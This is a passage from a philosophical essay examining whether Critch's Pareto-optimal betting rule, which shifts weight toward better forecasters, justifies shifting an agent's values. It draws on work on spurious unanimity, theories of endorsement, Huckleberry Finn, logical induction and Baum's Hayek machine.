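Although the rule moves weight the way Kelly betting moves wealth, it doesn't fit well with the idea that the parties stake weight for their own benefit. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, but the cake Alice receives isn't a logarithmic function of her weight. She gets nothing while her weight is below one third, half the cake between one third and two thirds, and all of it above that. If she were staking weight selfishly, she would be indifferent to any bet too small to carry her past a threshold, and very careful about the rest. The rule has her stake 90% on red wherever the thresholds lie.

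Weight also differs from money. Someone who spends ten pounds on dinner has ten pounds less for tomorrow, but a party loses no weight when the machine acts on that party's preferences. Weight is more like an exchange rate. If two parties' weights are three to one, the machine will give up as much as three units of the second party's utility to gain one unit for the first. On this view, the parties have a shared reason, but no private one, to stake their weight by the Kelly rule. The shared reason is that the arrangement as a whole is Pareto optimal only if weights move in this way. The bets then look altruistic, which is odd because people usually think of betting as selfish.

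A defender of the selfish reading can point out that Alice and Bob each want the bet, for purely selfish reasons, as long as half a cake is worth less than the threshold of 27, and that the rule makes the bet in exactly those cases. The weight Bob keeps after a red cake reflects how bad an outcome he was willing to accept in a world he thought unlikely, rather than compensating him for losing. Shifts of weight that cross no threshold change no decision, so they leave nobody worse off.

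This defence works if the parties choose a complete policy before any observation, because neither then needs to care about the other to reject a policy that both judge worse for themselves. It doesn't work for parts that bet one at a time and choose their own stakes, since those parts would have good reason to set their stakes with the thresholds in mind. Critch's theorem can therefore support a designer who builds the rule into an agent, but it gives little reason to expect that self-interested parts would arrive at the rule unaided. It also doesn't settle the starting weights, since always giving the cake to Bob is Pareto optimal too, and Alice would never agree to that.

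### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet, but they can't both be right about it. Their expected utilities add up to 54, but the cake will yield only 30. Similarly, the amounts expected for thrift and kindness add up to £10.95, though there is only £10 to divide. At the true chance of rain, the agreed plan saves £5.70 on average and gives away £4.30, so kindness gets less than it would from an even split.

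*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, a duellist expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, which is slightly better than calling it off. Whoever wins, the two utilities add up to −4, so if the men are evenly matched, each man's expected utility is really −2. If they had similar beliefs about who would win, they wouldn't fight. A Pareto principle based only on preferences would nevertheless rank the duel above no duel, because both men prefer it.

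Mongin (2015) calls it spurious unanimity when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, he imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to bring in foreign goods and people that will sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to leave it alone while making life a little more convenient. An international organisation that built the bridge because everyone wanted it would be acting on reasons that contradict each other.

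Mongin starts from the claim that someone who chooses on behalf of others needs reasons for the choice. A bare preference is not such a reason, so the reasons have to come from the people's own grounds for what they prefer. If those grounds conflict, they can't settle the choice without some further principle. Mongin doesn't conclude that the bridge should stay unbuilt. Likewise, Gilboa and the other two economists say only that society shouldn't cite the duellists' agreement as its justification for allowing the duel.

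In the standard theory of rational choice that Mongin uses, cases like this arise whenever two people differ at all in their probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. They will then be spuriously unanimous about infinitely many choices. These are also the conditions under which Critch's rule shifts weight in a way that matters.

Mongin also discusses an impossibility theorem that shows what is unusual about Critch's robot. Suppose an observer wants to respect every unanimous preference in a group whose members have different beliefs and different utilities, and also wants to be an ordinary rational agent, with one set of probabilities and one utility function. Under mild technical conditions, the observer can do both only by adopting some member's probabilities or utilities. Under a stricter version of the Pareto principle, it can't do both at all. Critch's robot avoids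 the contradiction by giving up the single utility function. It counts Alice's enjoyment nine times as heavily as Bob's if the cake is red, and the reverse if it is green. The shift in values that troubles people about the rule therefore comes from respecting every unanimous preference, including the spurious ones.

### Tests that screen out bets

Economists have tried to keep what is attractive about the Pareto principle while removing its support for bets. In the duel paper, Gilboa and colleagues restrict the principle to choices where everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. They prove that society satisfies the restricted principle exactly when its probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities (or, more generally, a linear combination of them) and its utility function is a combination of theirs. The two sets of weights are separate. If the weights in each set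 were equal, the robot would put the chance of a red cake at 50% and count Alice and Bob equally, so it would halve the cake. An agent made of thrift and kindness could start by averaging their forecasts, then give thrift's forecasts more weight as wet days accumulated, without changing the weights on saving and giving.

A later proposal requires less agreement. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades. In one, Alice prefers apples, Bob prefers bananas, and they swap. In the other, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will be above 100 dollars a barrel next year, because she thinks the chance is two-thirds and he thinks it is one-third. The two trades are mathematically identical, but tastes can't be mistaken, whereas Ann and Bill can't both have the right probability.

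Under their test, one option beats another if everyone affected prefers it by their own beliefs, and if some single belief would also lead all of them to prefer it. That belief need not be true, and nobody need hold it. The fruit passes and the oil bet fails. The test still allows people to share risks. A computer scientist who is 90% sure that her company will succeed, but can't afford to lose a million dollars, might sell half of the profits to an investor who puts the chance at 30% and can afford the loss. Their deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, since both would still want it if they shared either estimate.

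The bet on the cake fails this test. Alice prefers it to half a cake only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob prefers it only if the chance is below one third. The plan for the ten pounds also fails, because any chance of rain that makes it good for thrift makes it bad for kindness. A plan to save more on wet days could pass if the savings were for something that rain affects, such as repairing a leaky roof.

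The test leaves the bet and an even split of the cake unranked. The bet fails the test, but the split doesn't beat it either, since Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes a more demanding approach by the economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong. They treat the parties' own beliefs and every belief in between as reasonable, and count one option as better only if it is better under all of them. Applied to each person separately, this standard also leaves the bet and the split unranked, because the bet is good for Alice if red is 90% likely. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong therefore also compare weighted sums of people's utilities. If Alice and Bob count equally, the even split is better under every belief, by 40 to 30.

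That verdict depends on comparing Alice's utility with Bob's, and it doesn't apply to the ten pounds. If a pound saved and a pound given count equally, the total is ten whatever the parts agree to, so their bet only moves money from one cause to the other. In that case the criticism shows that the parts don't both gain, but not that the agent as a whole loses anything.

Blume and colleagues point out a drawback of each kind of test. A test that requires an improvement under many beliefs will rank few options. A test that allows a different belief to justify each comparison may rank a first option above a second, and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third.

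### What bets cost the people who make them

Blume and colleagues prove that if at least two people who disagree both receive something, an arrangement that is Pareto optimal by people's own beliefs can't also be Pareto optimal under the true probabilities, whatever those are. The proof compares how much each person would gain from a little more consumption. For the arrangement to be optimal by their own beliefs, the ratio between these gains has to vary across courses of events in line with the ratio of their probabilities. For it to be optimal under a single set of probabilities, the ratio between the gains has to be the same in every course of events. Both conditions can't hold when people disagree. The result assumes smoothly diminishing returns to consumption, so it doesn't cover the ten pounds as described, where every pound counts the same.

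Blume and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by simulating an economy with two people. Each period, one person earns two thirds of the total income and the other earns one third, with equal chances. One person knows the chances are equal, while the other is slightly pessimistic and thinks the chance of a bad period is 55%. If they can bet on everything, the pessimist's consumption falls, on average, from 0.493 to 0.432 of the total over 100 periods and keeps falling towards zero. Compared with an economy in which both know the true chances, the pessimist's loss is equivalent to a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption. The pessimist attributes the losses to bad luck and expects to recover.

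They then tried various restrictions. They let both people's beliefs range from 45% to 55% and measured the welfare of the worse-off person under the worst combination of beliefs. On a scale where −2 is what each would get if both knew the truth, free betting gave −2.139. Allowing only saving and borrowing, with no bets, gave −2.011. A cap on debt at two years' average income gave −2.083. Free betting did better only if beliefs stayed very close to the truth, for example between 49% and 51%. The best cap on debt was 36% of a year's income, just above the 33% that people needed to even out their good and bad periods.

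In an agent made of parts, a limit on how much weight a part can lose would correspond to a cap on debt. The simulations suggest that such a limit could protect a part from ruin while still allowing trades that don't depend on disagreement. They don't show that every part would gain. Because thrift's forecast of rain is correct, banning the ten-pound bet would cost thrift an average of 70p and leave kindness better off by the same amount.

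### Replies to the objection

The original reason for allowing such bets was political. Critch and Russell had in mind two nations deciding whether to build one powerful AI system together or race to build two. A nation that thinks its own forecasts are better will find a shared system more attractive if the system rewards good forecasts. Even a spuriously unanimous agreement could be worth having if it prevents an arms race. This argument is good for nations but much weaker for the parts of a single mind, because a value such as kindness can't separate from the agent and build another, though it might cause problems in other ways.

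Another reply appeals to consent. Bob agreed to the bet, so he has no complaint when the cake turns out red. Mongin leaves room for this reply by distinguishing what people decide from what they prefer. A unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate even if the voters' preferences don't amount to a reason for it. If the parts of an agent had actually agreed to such a bargain, their agreement would be a reason to shift their weights, whether or not their aims deserved it. That would defeat the third premise of the original worry, which says that weight should depend only on what bears on desert. But an agent's parts seldom make such agreements. The theorem shows that they would have preferred the bargain, and without an agreement, the bargain's force comes entirely from those preferences, whose standing is in dispute.

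A third defence is that nobody knows the true probabilities, so anyone who overrules the parties must be replacing their opinions with another. This is a fair complaint against a regulator who claims to know the odds, but it doesn't count against the test that Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2013, which rejects a bet only when no single probability could justify it to both sides. Applying that test to the cake doesn't require knowing whether Alice or Bob is mistaken.

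The objection can also go too far, as when Mongin extends it to cases where everybody agrees about the facts. In a second version of the bridge story, both groups know that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group accepts the second effect for the sake of the first, and the other does the reverse. Mongin thinks that their shared support still carries no weight. But many ordinary compromises are like this. Thrift and kindness might both favour buying a coat from a charity shop, one because it is cheap and the other because the money goes to charity. If such agreements carried no weight, parts with different aims could hardly ever reach one that did. It is safer to confine the objection to agreements that depend on conflicting beliefs. It would then still undermine the bets on the cake and the rain, but not the agreement to buy the coat.

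### Whether parts of one mind can disagree in the right way

Critch's theorem assumes that the parties disagree and don't want to change their minds, even though they know each other's beliefs, know that they know them, and so on. Critch calls this assumption critical. Critch and Russell add that a lasting disagreement would be enough if the machine can't resolve it for the parties.

Ideal reasoners would find it hard to sustain such disagreements. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, they must arrive at the same probabilities if their results are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's result, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. So if the parts of a mind are ideal reasoners and still disagree, either they started from different probabilities or their current probabilities aren't common knowledge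 among them.

Mongin gives an example of how much the second possibility can matter. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. They then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Both have drawn white, but each assumes that the other drew black, so both say odd. An observer who knows the set-up and hears both answers can work out that both balls were white and that the number is therefore even. The two people would also change their minds if they heard each other's answers.

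*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar point against the restricted principle from the duel paper. The members of a group may agree on probabilities just because they haven't pooled what they know, and the restricted principle may then commit society to a choice they would all reject if they had pooled it. The 2024 paper also notes that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the principle would already know enough to pool their information.

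The point applies at least as strongly to bets between parts of a mind. If the part that values thrift forecasts rain better because it has seen a barometer, the obvious remedy is to show the barometer to the part that values kindness. Critch recognises the problem and suggests that a party might give up some weight in exchange for information. A part could then still gain weight through what it knows, but only once and by an agreed amount, and the other part would be better informed. Under the betting rule, the part that values kindness keeps losing weight because of a mistake that the agent could have corrected.

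That leaves parts that started from different probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues point to the enormous volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that people often keep disagreeing even when they know they disagree. Parts of a mind might do the same if they had learned from different experiences, or if each was so specialised that it couldn't use the other's evidence. But a part that can't use the other's evidence may not be able to understand its beliefs either, and then it can't have the mutual knowledge that the theorem requires. A designer who could read both parts might make the bargain for them, but could instead combine their forecasts and leave their weights unchanged.

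Seeing the same evidence from then on doesn't undo the effect of different starting points. Suppose that kindness begins with no idea how often it rains, treats every possible frequency as equally likely, and learns from each day's weather by Bayes' rule. After 60 wet days in the first 100, it puts the chance of rain at 59.8%, almost the same as thrift. But the odds in thrift's favour are by then about 8 to 1, slightly worse for kindness than the 7.5 to 1 it would have faced if it had kept forecasting 50%. Learning helps kindness later. After 300 typical days, the odds are about 14 to 1, compared with 420 to 1 if it had stayed at 50%. Learning greatly slows kindness's losses but doesn't restore the weight it has already lost.

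The case for keeping those losses depends on when the parts make their agreement. If they made it on the first day, while they still disagreed, a Pareto optimal policy has to weight them by their whole forecasting record since then. If they first consider an agreement on day 100, when both expect rain on about 60% of days, they have almost nothing left to bet on. They could fix their weights at one half each, and neither part could suggest a change that both would noticeably prefer. The theorem gives them no reason to reward forecasts made before they agreed, and it is hard to say when the parts of a person, or of a trained neural network, would have done so.

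## Whether accuracy is evidence that a value deserves weight

If an agent's parts had agreed to bet, that agreement could justify shifting weight to the better forecaster, even if good forecasting showed nothing about anyone's aims. Without an agreement, the shift is justified only if a part's forecasting record is some evidence that its aims deserve weight, which the second premise of the original worry denies. People who find such a link absurd usually think a value should count because the agent endorses it. That standard also has problems, which are easier to see once endorsement is defined more exactly than as approval on reflection.

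### Three accounts of endorsement

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, defines endorsement through desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. An agent's will is the first-order desire that moves it to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. It is a second-order volition if the agent also wants that first-order desire to be its will. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand it, while wanting never to act on it. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition for it, and so doesn't endorse it.

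Frankfurt imagines two addicts who always give in to their cravings. One hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which desire they should act on. Wantons can reason skilfully about how to get the drug and can even feel torn about taking it, but they don't care which desire they act on.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, starts from judgements about what is good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit the opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing nothing good about doing so. The player desires this but doesn't value it. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that the person would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. These judgements are mainly about what to do, and only secondarily about which desires should lead to action.

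Bratman (2017) argues in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that people govern themselves when a coherent practical standpoint guides what they do. That standpoint includes plans and general policies, including policies about how much weight to give different considerations. Roughly, a person endorses a desire by adopting a policy of treating it as a reason, as long as they follow the policy and it fits with their other policies. A policy can settle matters that judgement leaves open. Bratman discusses Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He can't compare the two values, but he can decide to stay and stick to that decision.

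An agent might endorse kindness by wanting to act on it, by judging that giving is worthwhile, or by having a policy of taking other people's needs into account. These usually go together, but someone with a policy of giving away a tenth of their income might still judge that they ought to give more.

Endorsement differs from the strength of a desire on all three accounts. Watson points out that "what one most wants" can mean the object of one's strongest desire or what one values most. Endorsement also differs from how often a person acts on a desire. Every morning, a person may act on a weak wish to listen to the radio because no other desire opposes it. If kindness has 45% of the weight and thrift has 55%, and the stakes for both are equal in every choice, kindness never prevails.

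Endorsement also differs from credence in a moral theory, which is how likely a person thinks the theory is to be true. Someone might be 70% confident that morality requires large gifts to charity, yet have no policy of making them and no wish for that belief to influence what they do. An agent could weight each moral theory by its credence in that theory when deciding what to do, but it would need a reason to adopt that rule.

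### The accurate addict

Suppose that the unwilling addict's craving accurately predicts which evenings the dealer will be in, how long the money will last and when withdrawal will start, while the wish to quit makes vague, hopeful predictions about all of these. If the two bet against each other, the craving will end up with nearly all the weight. But its accuracy is no reason to take the drug, since knowing when the dealer is in would be just as useful to someone who wanted to avoid him.

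Bets on the addict's own behaviour are even less informative about worth. Suppose the addict takes the drug on nine days out of ten. The craving puts the chance at 90% each day, and the wish to quit puts it at 40%. Over ten typical days, the odds in the craving's favour grow by a factor of

(0.9/0.4)⁹ × (0.1/0.6) ≈ 246

An addict takes the drug often because the craving is strong, so the craving's forecasting record is partly a measure of its power. Each time it gains weight for forecasting better, it has more power to make its next forecast come true. The wish to quit could keep its weight by giving the same 90% chance of relapse as the craving, but the addict would be no more willing to take the drug than before.

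*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a similar worry about whole people. Someone who rejects a good course of action because they predict that they won't follow it seems to treat their own choices as facts about their situation to work around, which distances them from their own agency. David Velleman's view of agency gives prediction a larger role. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains, an agent who predicts that they will do one of the things their desires make possible thereby authorises that action and strengthens the motive for it. But the prediction has to be the agent's own. If Velleman is right, the addict has good reason not to adopt the craving's forecast, because expecting to relapse would make relapse more likely.

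No observation can score a value the way the evening's weather scores a forecast. If it rains, thrift's forecast was more accurate than kindness's, but that doesn't settle whether it is better to give ten pounds away or save it. Watson contrasts two views of what reason can do. On the view he associates with Hume, reason works out probabilities and consequences but cannot determine how much the outcomes are worth. On Plato's view, reason also judges their worth. Watson sides with Plato, but he still lists an agent's probability estimates separately from its values, and has the two combine to produce a judgement about what to do. A better forecast can therefore change what an agent should do without changing what it should value.

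A cruel part of an agent might forecast other people's pain accurately because it needs to, and a compassionate part with the opposite aim might make exactly the same forecasts. So a part with bad aims can have a good forecasting record, but some forecasts are still evidence about a part's aims.

### Values that depend on a belief

A man might want to take a herbal tonic every day because he thinks it protects his heart. If the tonic does nothing, his reason for wanting it no longer holds. Some philosophers hold that a desire's authority depends partly on good information. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk because it is familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make things worse.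 A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) starts from a view closer to Frankfurt's, that to value something is to desire to desire it. Lewis argues that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it when they were as fully acquainted with it in imagination as they could be.

Neither theory gives a desire extra authority just because the part that holds it is well informed. Both ask what the person would want if the person had the information. This suggests that we can tell which forecasting errors matter by correcting an error, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the desire survives. Correcting a forecast to a 60% chance of rain would leave the desire to give intact. Correcting the belief that a charity's gifts reach people would end the desire to give to that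 charity, but not the desire to help people. The second error counts against one plan for helping people, and the remedy is to correct the error. Taking weight from kindness makes sense only if the error can't be corrected and kindness would keep directing money to the charity. Even then, the reason would be that its influence does no good, not that helping people is less important.

Acquaintance with something can also favour a desire that the agent disowns. Watson observes that a being with no appetite for food could never fully understand the value people place on dining. By the same reasoning, the craving might reflect some knowledge of the drug that the wish to quit doesn't. But the full acquaintance that Lewis requires would have to include withdrawal and the years that follow as well as the high. Watson also warns that some desires make their object seem worthwhile only while the person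 feels them.

A desire can deserve to keep its authority even if more information would destroy it. Allan Gibbard noted in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that being vividly aware of what people's insides are like could put someone off eating in company. That reaction would come from disgust, and would hardly show that dinner with friends is worthless.

### Predicting later satisfaction

A part might also forecast how the agent will feel about its choices. The part that values kindness might predict that the agent will be glad next week that it gave the ten pounds away, while the part that values thrift predicts regret. If the first part keeps being right, its record seems relevant to how the agent should spend its money.

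People are often wrong about their future feelings. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked students in relationships how happy they would be two months after a break-up. The average forecast was about 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while students who had been through a break-up rated their happiness at about 5.4. The study compared different people, so it can't show how wrong any one student was. Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argue, in *Accuracy and Artifact*, that such gaps are partly due to the wording of the questions. People asked how they will feel in general may answer as if asked how they will feel about the event.

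Exaggerated forecasts may still put options in roughly the right order. Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed earlier studies in 2012 to see whether people who expected to feel better than others actually did. They found a correlation of about 0.28, which means the forecasts accounted for only about 8% of the variation in people's later feelings. A part of an agent would therefore need a long record before we could learn much from its success.

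Current desires can distort these predictions. In *Predicting Hunger*, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some would receive it in the late afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry. Of this group, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just had lunch. Their appetite at the time of choosing seems to have affected what they thought they would want a week later.

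The part of an agent that wants something may be a poor judge of how satisfying it will be. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Some saw his photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. Those who saw only the other woman's report made errors about half as large. Her report was useful evidence, but that is no reason to let her preferences decide whom the others date. An agent can likewise believe a part's forecast of satisfaction without giving more weight to that part's aims.

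Satisfaction also isn't the point of every value. A part might correctly predict that caring for a dying parent will be miserable. That is a reason to arrange help, but it doesn't show that the care isn't worth giving.

A forecast is relevant to a value's worth when that worth depends on what is forecast. The wish to give depends on whether gifts help people, and the wish to take a holiday depends on whether the agent will enjoy it. The chance of rain has no bearing on the worth of thrift or kindness, and a forecast of which desire will win measures only how strong the desires are. The second premise is false as a general claim, but it is true of the rain forecasts, and that is enough to make the shift towards thrift unjustified.

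### Learning what is right from the weather

In the proof of Critch's theorem, the weights are a single agent's beliefs about a hidden coin. Critch suggests treating the coin as a hidden variable that determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct to pursue. On this reading, either thrift's forecasts about rain are right and the agent ought to save, or kindness's forecasts are right and the agent ought to give. If thrift predicts more rain than kindness does, every wet day is evidence that the agent ought to save.

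People call this reading a type error because observations can count for or against a belief but not a utility function. A belief assigns probabilities to observations, whereas a utility function only ranks outcomes, so Bayes' rule provides no factor for updating the utility function's weight. In the hidden-coin story, all the probabilities come from the beliefs, and each utility function gains or loses weight only because the coin ties it to one of them. Critch admits that this is a little unnatural and calls the variable a fiction that implies a correlation between "is" and "ought". The correlation appears in the mathematics even if both parties keep their own beliefs and values separate.

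Someone might nevertheless think that there is a real but weaker correlation, perhaps because care and honesty improve both a person's forecasts and their values. Suppose that one of the two rain forecasts is right, and that the part with the right forecast also has the worthier aims with probability r. If p is the agent's confidence that thrift's forecast is right, the chance that thrift's aims are the worthier ones is

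r · p + (1 − r) · (1 − p)

An agent that set thrift's weight equal to this chance would get the following results.

| Chance that the right forecaster has the worthier aims (r) | Thrift's weight after 100 typical days | After 300 typical days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 89.8% |
| 100% | 88% | 99.8% |

The betting rule produces the result in the last row, where forecasts and values are perfectly linked. If r is 60%, no amount of rain can raise thrift's weight above 60%. So someone who accepts that accuracy is some evidence of worth can still object to odds of 420 to 1.

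Many people feel that moral questions have right answers, which they can find by observing the world. Critch's suggestion that a shift of weight might produce this feeling is plausible, because the shift would resemble ordinary learning. Events would cause it without any decision, the person would grow more confident as evidence came in, and the old view would come to look like a mistake. But if kindness had been the part that predicted a 60% chance of rain, the same weather would have left the agent just as sure that it had discovered the importance of giving. Since the feeling would be the same in both cases, it can't show which discovery, if either, is genuine.

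### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Endorsement avoids this problem, since the rain doesn't affect what the agent approves of, but it fails in a different kind of case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is travelling with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has never questioned his society's view that helping a slave escape is wrong. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he meets two slave hunters he finds that he can't, and he lies to protect Jim.

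In *Moral Worth*, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly reads Huck as moved by his gradual discovery of Jim's humanity. On this reading, he acts for the reasons that make the act right, while believing that it is wrong. If so, all three accounts of endorsement favour the wrong side, because Huck wants his conscience to win, judges that he ought to turn Jim in, and plans to do so.

Arpaly also imagines two good people, Diana and Deirdre, whom a clever teacher convinces that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana cares about doing whatever is right, so she starts doing it. Deirdre cares directly about the things that make actions right, such as people's wellbeing, so she keeps refusing and says she would rather be wrong. An agent that gave weight only to the values it endorsed would behave like Diana, so a bad argument could corrupt it.

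Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck is so unaware of what he is doing. Twain introduced public readings of the episode with the doctrine that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". Holton takes this to mean that Huck is caught between his conscience and a motive that even he can recognise as moral. On this reading, Huck half endorses what he does. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) argues that a person can rationally make two judgements about what is best at once, which would fit Huck well. Holton's reading makes the case less damaging to endorsement, but if Huck endorses both sides, he can't use endorsement to decide which to follow.

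A forecasting test would have helped Huck a little. Later in the novel, he is surprised that Jim grieves for his wife and children just as a white father would. Someone who defended slavery partly because they believed enslaved people cared little for their families would have predicted this badly. Other parts of Huck's conscience could not be tested this way. Holton quotes Twain's recollection that the preachers of his childhood taught that God approved of slavery, which no event on the river could have disproved. A slave trader might also have predicted Jim's grief perfectly and used it to control him.

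### Who does the endorsing

Watson raised a problem for Frankfurt's account that becomes more serious when an agent consists of parts. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to an inner conflict only adds more competing desires. A person might not care which of their second-order desires wins, and appealing to third-order desires would raise the same question. Frankfurt answered in 1971 that a person can stop the regress by identifying decisively with a desire, which leaves no further question to ask. Watson replied that this is arbitrary unless something explains why the decisive desire has authority. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted the idea of a decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt then turned to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*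 describe as an absence of restlessness or resistance to one's motives.

If an agent consists only of parts, its endorsement must come from those parts, which already have weights. Suppose an agent made up of thrift and kindness judges how the weights have moved after 100 days of betting, counting each part's approval or disapproval in proportion to its weight. Thrift has 88% of the weight, so the agent approves. After 300 days, kindness has only 0.2%. The agent would then feel almost no resistance to being thrifty, and so would meet Frankfurt's later test, but only because the part that would have objected has almost no influence.

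Watson's own account only partly solves this problem. He argues that people can reject a value only from the standpoint of their other values, so they can never step back from all of them at once. Criticizing a value therefore doesn't require ever higher orders of desire. But if betting has already changed most of an agent's values, it has also changed the standpoint from which the agent judges that change. A policy of the kind Bratman describes, adopted before the betting began, would preserve some of the earlier standpoint, but it would protect kindness only as long as the agent didn't reconsider the policy using the new weights.

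The regress doesn't favour forecasting over endorsement, since bets also start from weights that no forecast has justified, but it does limit what endorsement can prove. Frankfurt says that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on accounts like his and Watson's, the attitudes that make an action a person's own needn't be rational or well informed. These accounts explain what makes a value belong to an agent, and an agent can wholeheartedly endorse a bad value. To show that a value deserves weight, endorsement would have to rest on reasons that bear on the value, such as what it does for people. Those reasons would then provide most of the evidence, though the agent's approval can still matter as a sign that it has considered them.

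### Weight as a settlement

The third premise, which ties weight to desert alone, doesn't fit the way parties to a bargain divide control. As Critch points out, no party will accept less than it could get from its best alternative to an agreement. Suppose a couple are buying a robot together, and only one of them could afford a robot alone. That partner can hold out for more say over what the shared robot does and might end up with 60% of the weight, but nobody would infer that this partner's wishes are worth more.

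The same holds inside a mind. A craving that can keep an agent awake all night has a strong alternative to cooperating, while a liking for poetry has almost none. A settlement between them would probably give the craving more weight, and the agent might be wise to accept it to get some sleep. So the third premise is too narrow. But the terms of a settlement can also be unfair, and Critch warns that parties may exaggerate their alternatives or misreport their beliefs to gain a larger share. An agent that objects to rewarding threats has a reason unrelated to forecasts to reject the craving's terms.

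Some philosophers have also used the idea of a bargain to explain why a person should stick to earlier decisions. Bratman objects that the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later self breaks the deal. Thrift and kindness don't have this problem at first, because both will still be there tomorrow. But after 300 days of losing bets, kindness is still there but can do very little if thrift breaks the deal, so it is not much better off than the earlier self in Bratman's objection.

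If weight is treated as the settlement of bets between values, losing weight is not evidence that a value matters less. Suppose thrift and kindness had fairly agreed to bet, and kindness lost. Thrift would then have a claim to decide how the agent spends its money, but the agent would have no reason to think that helping people matters less than before.

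## What internal markets pay their parts for

Thrift grew rich because its market paid only for accurate forecasts of rain. A designer could pay an agent's parts for something else, such as earning a reward or keeping a promise, and other parts would then grow rich. So the first premise of the original worry, that a part's weight rises with its forecasting record, is true of only some internal markets.

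### Betting on proofs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market that pays for forecasts about mathematics. Each statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The traders are computer programs that use each day's prices to choose what to buy and sell, while a slower process proves theorems one by one.

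Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first and sells three of the second and one of the third, for a net cost of $2.47. Once "1 + 1 = 2" is proved, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. The trader ends up $1.53 ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is false, or 53 cents ahead if it is true.

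Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If two statements cost 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5. If a proof then shows that at least one of the two is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody learns which one it is. The market therefore pays traders for noticing inconsistent prices as well as for knowing facts.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a market a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. A market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would not qualify, because a trader that bought one share a day would gain 50 cents every day after the statement was proved. The prices in a logical inductor must therefore come to reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit.

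In this market, traders gain wealth by forecasting well, but this doesn't give any aims more weight. Their success affects only the prices, which are the reasoner's beliefs, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm doesn't make decisions. The worry would return if a designer let the richest trader decide how to spend the agent's ten pounds.

### Buying and selling the right to act

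In the 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Baum designed a market that pays for results. It is called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, set out its basic rule. At each step, the parts bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward that the action brings, and then sells the right to the next winner. A part's gain is therefore

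reward + next owner's bid − its own bid

For example, an agent might receive a reward of 10 for a good dinner. A shopping part buys the right to act for 3 and fetches the ingredients. A cooking part then pays the shopping part 6, cooks, and collects the 10. Shopping gains 3 and cooking gains 4, although only cooking receives a reward directly. If the shopping part had brought home the wrong ingredients, no cooking part would have bid 6 for them. The payments solve a credit assignment problem by rewarding early steps that make later success possible.

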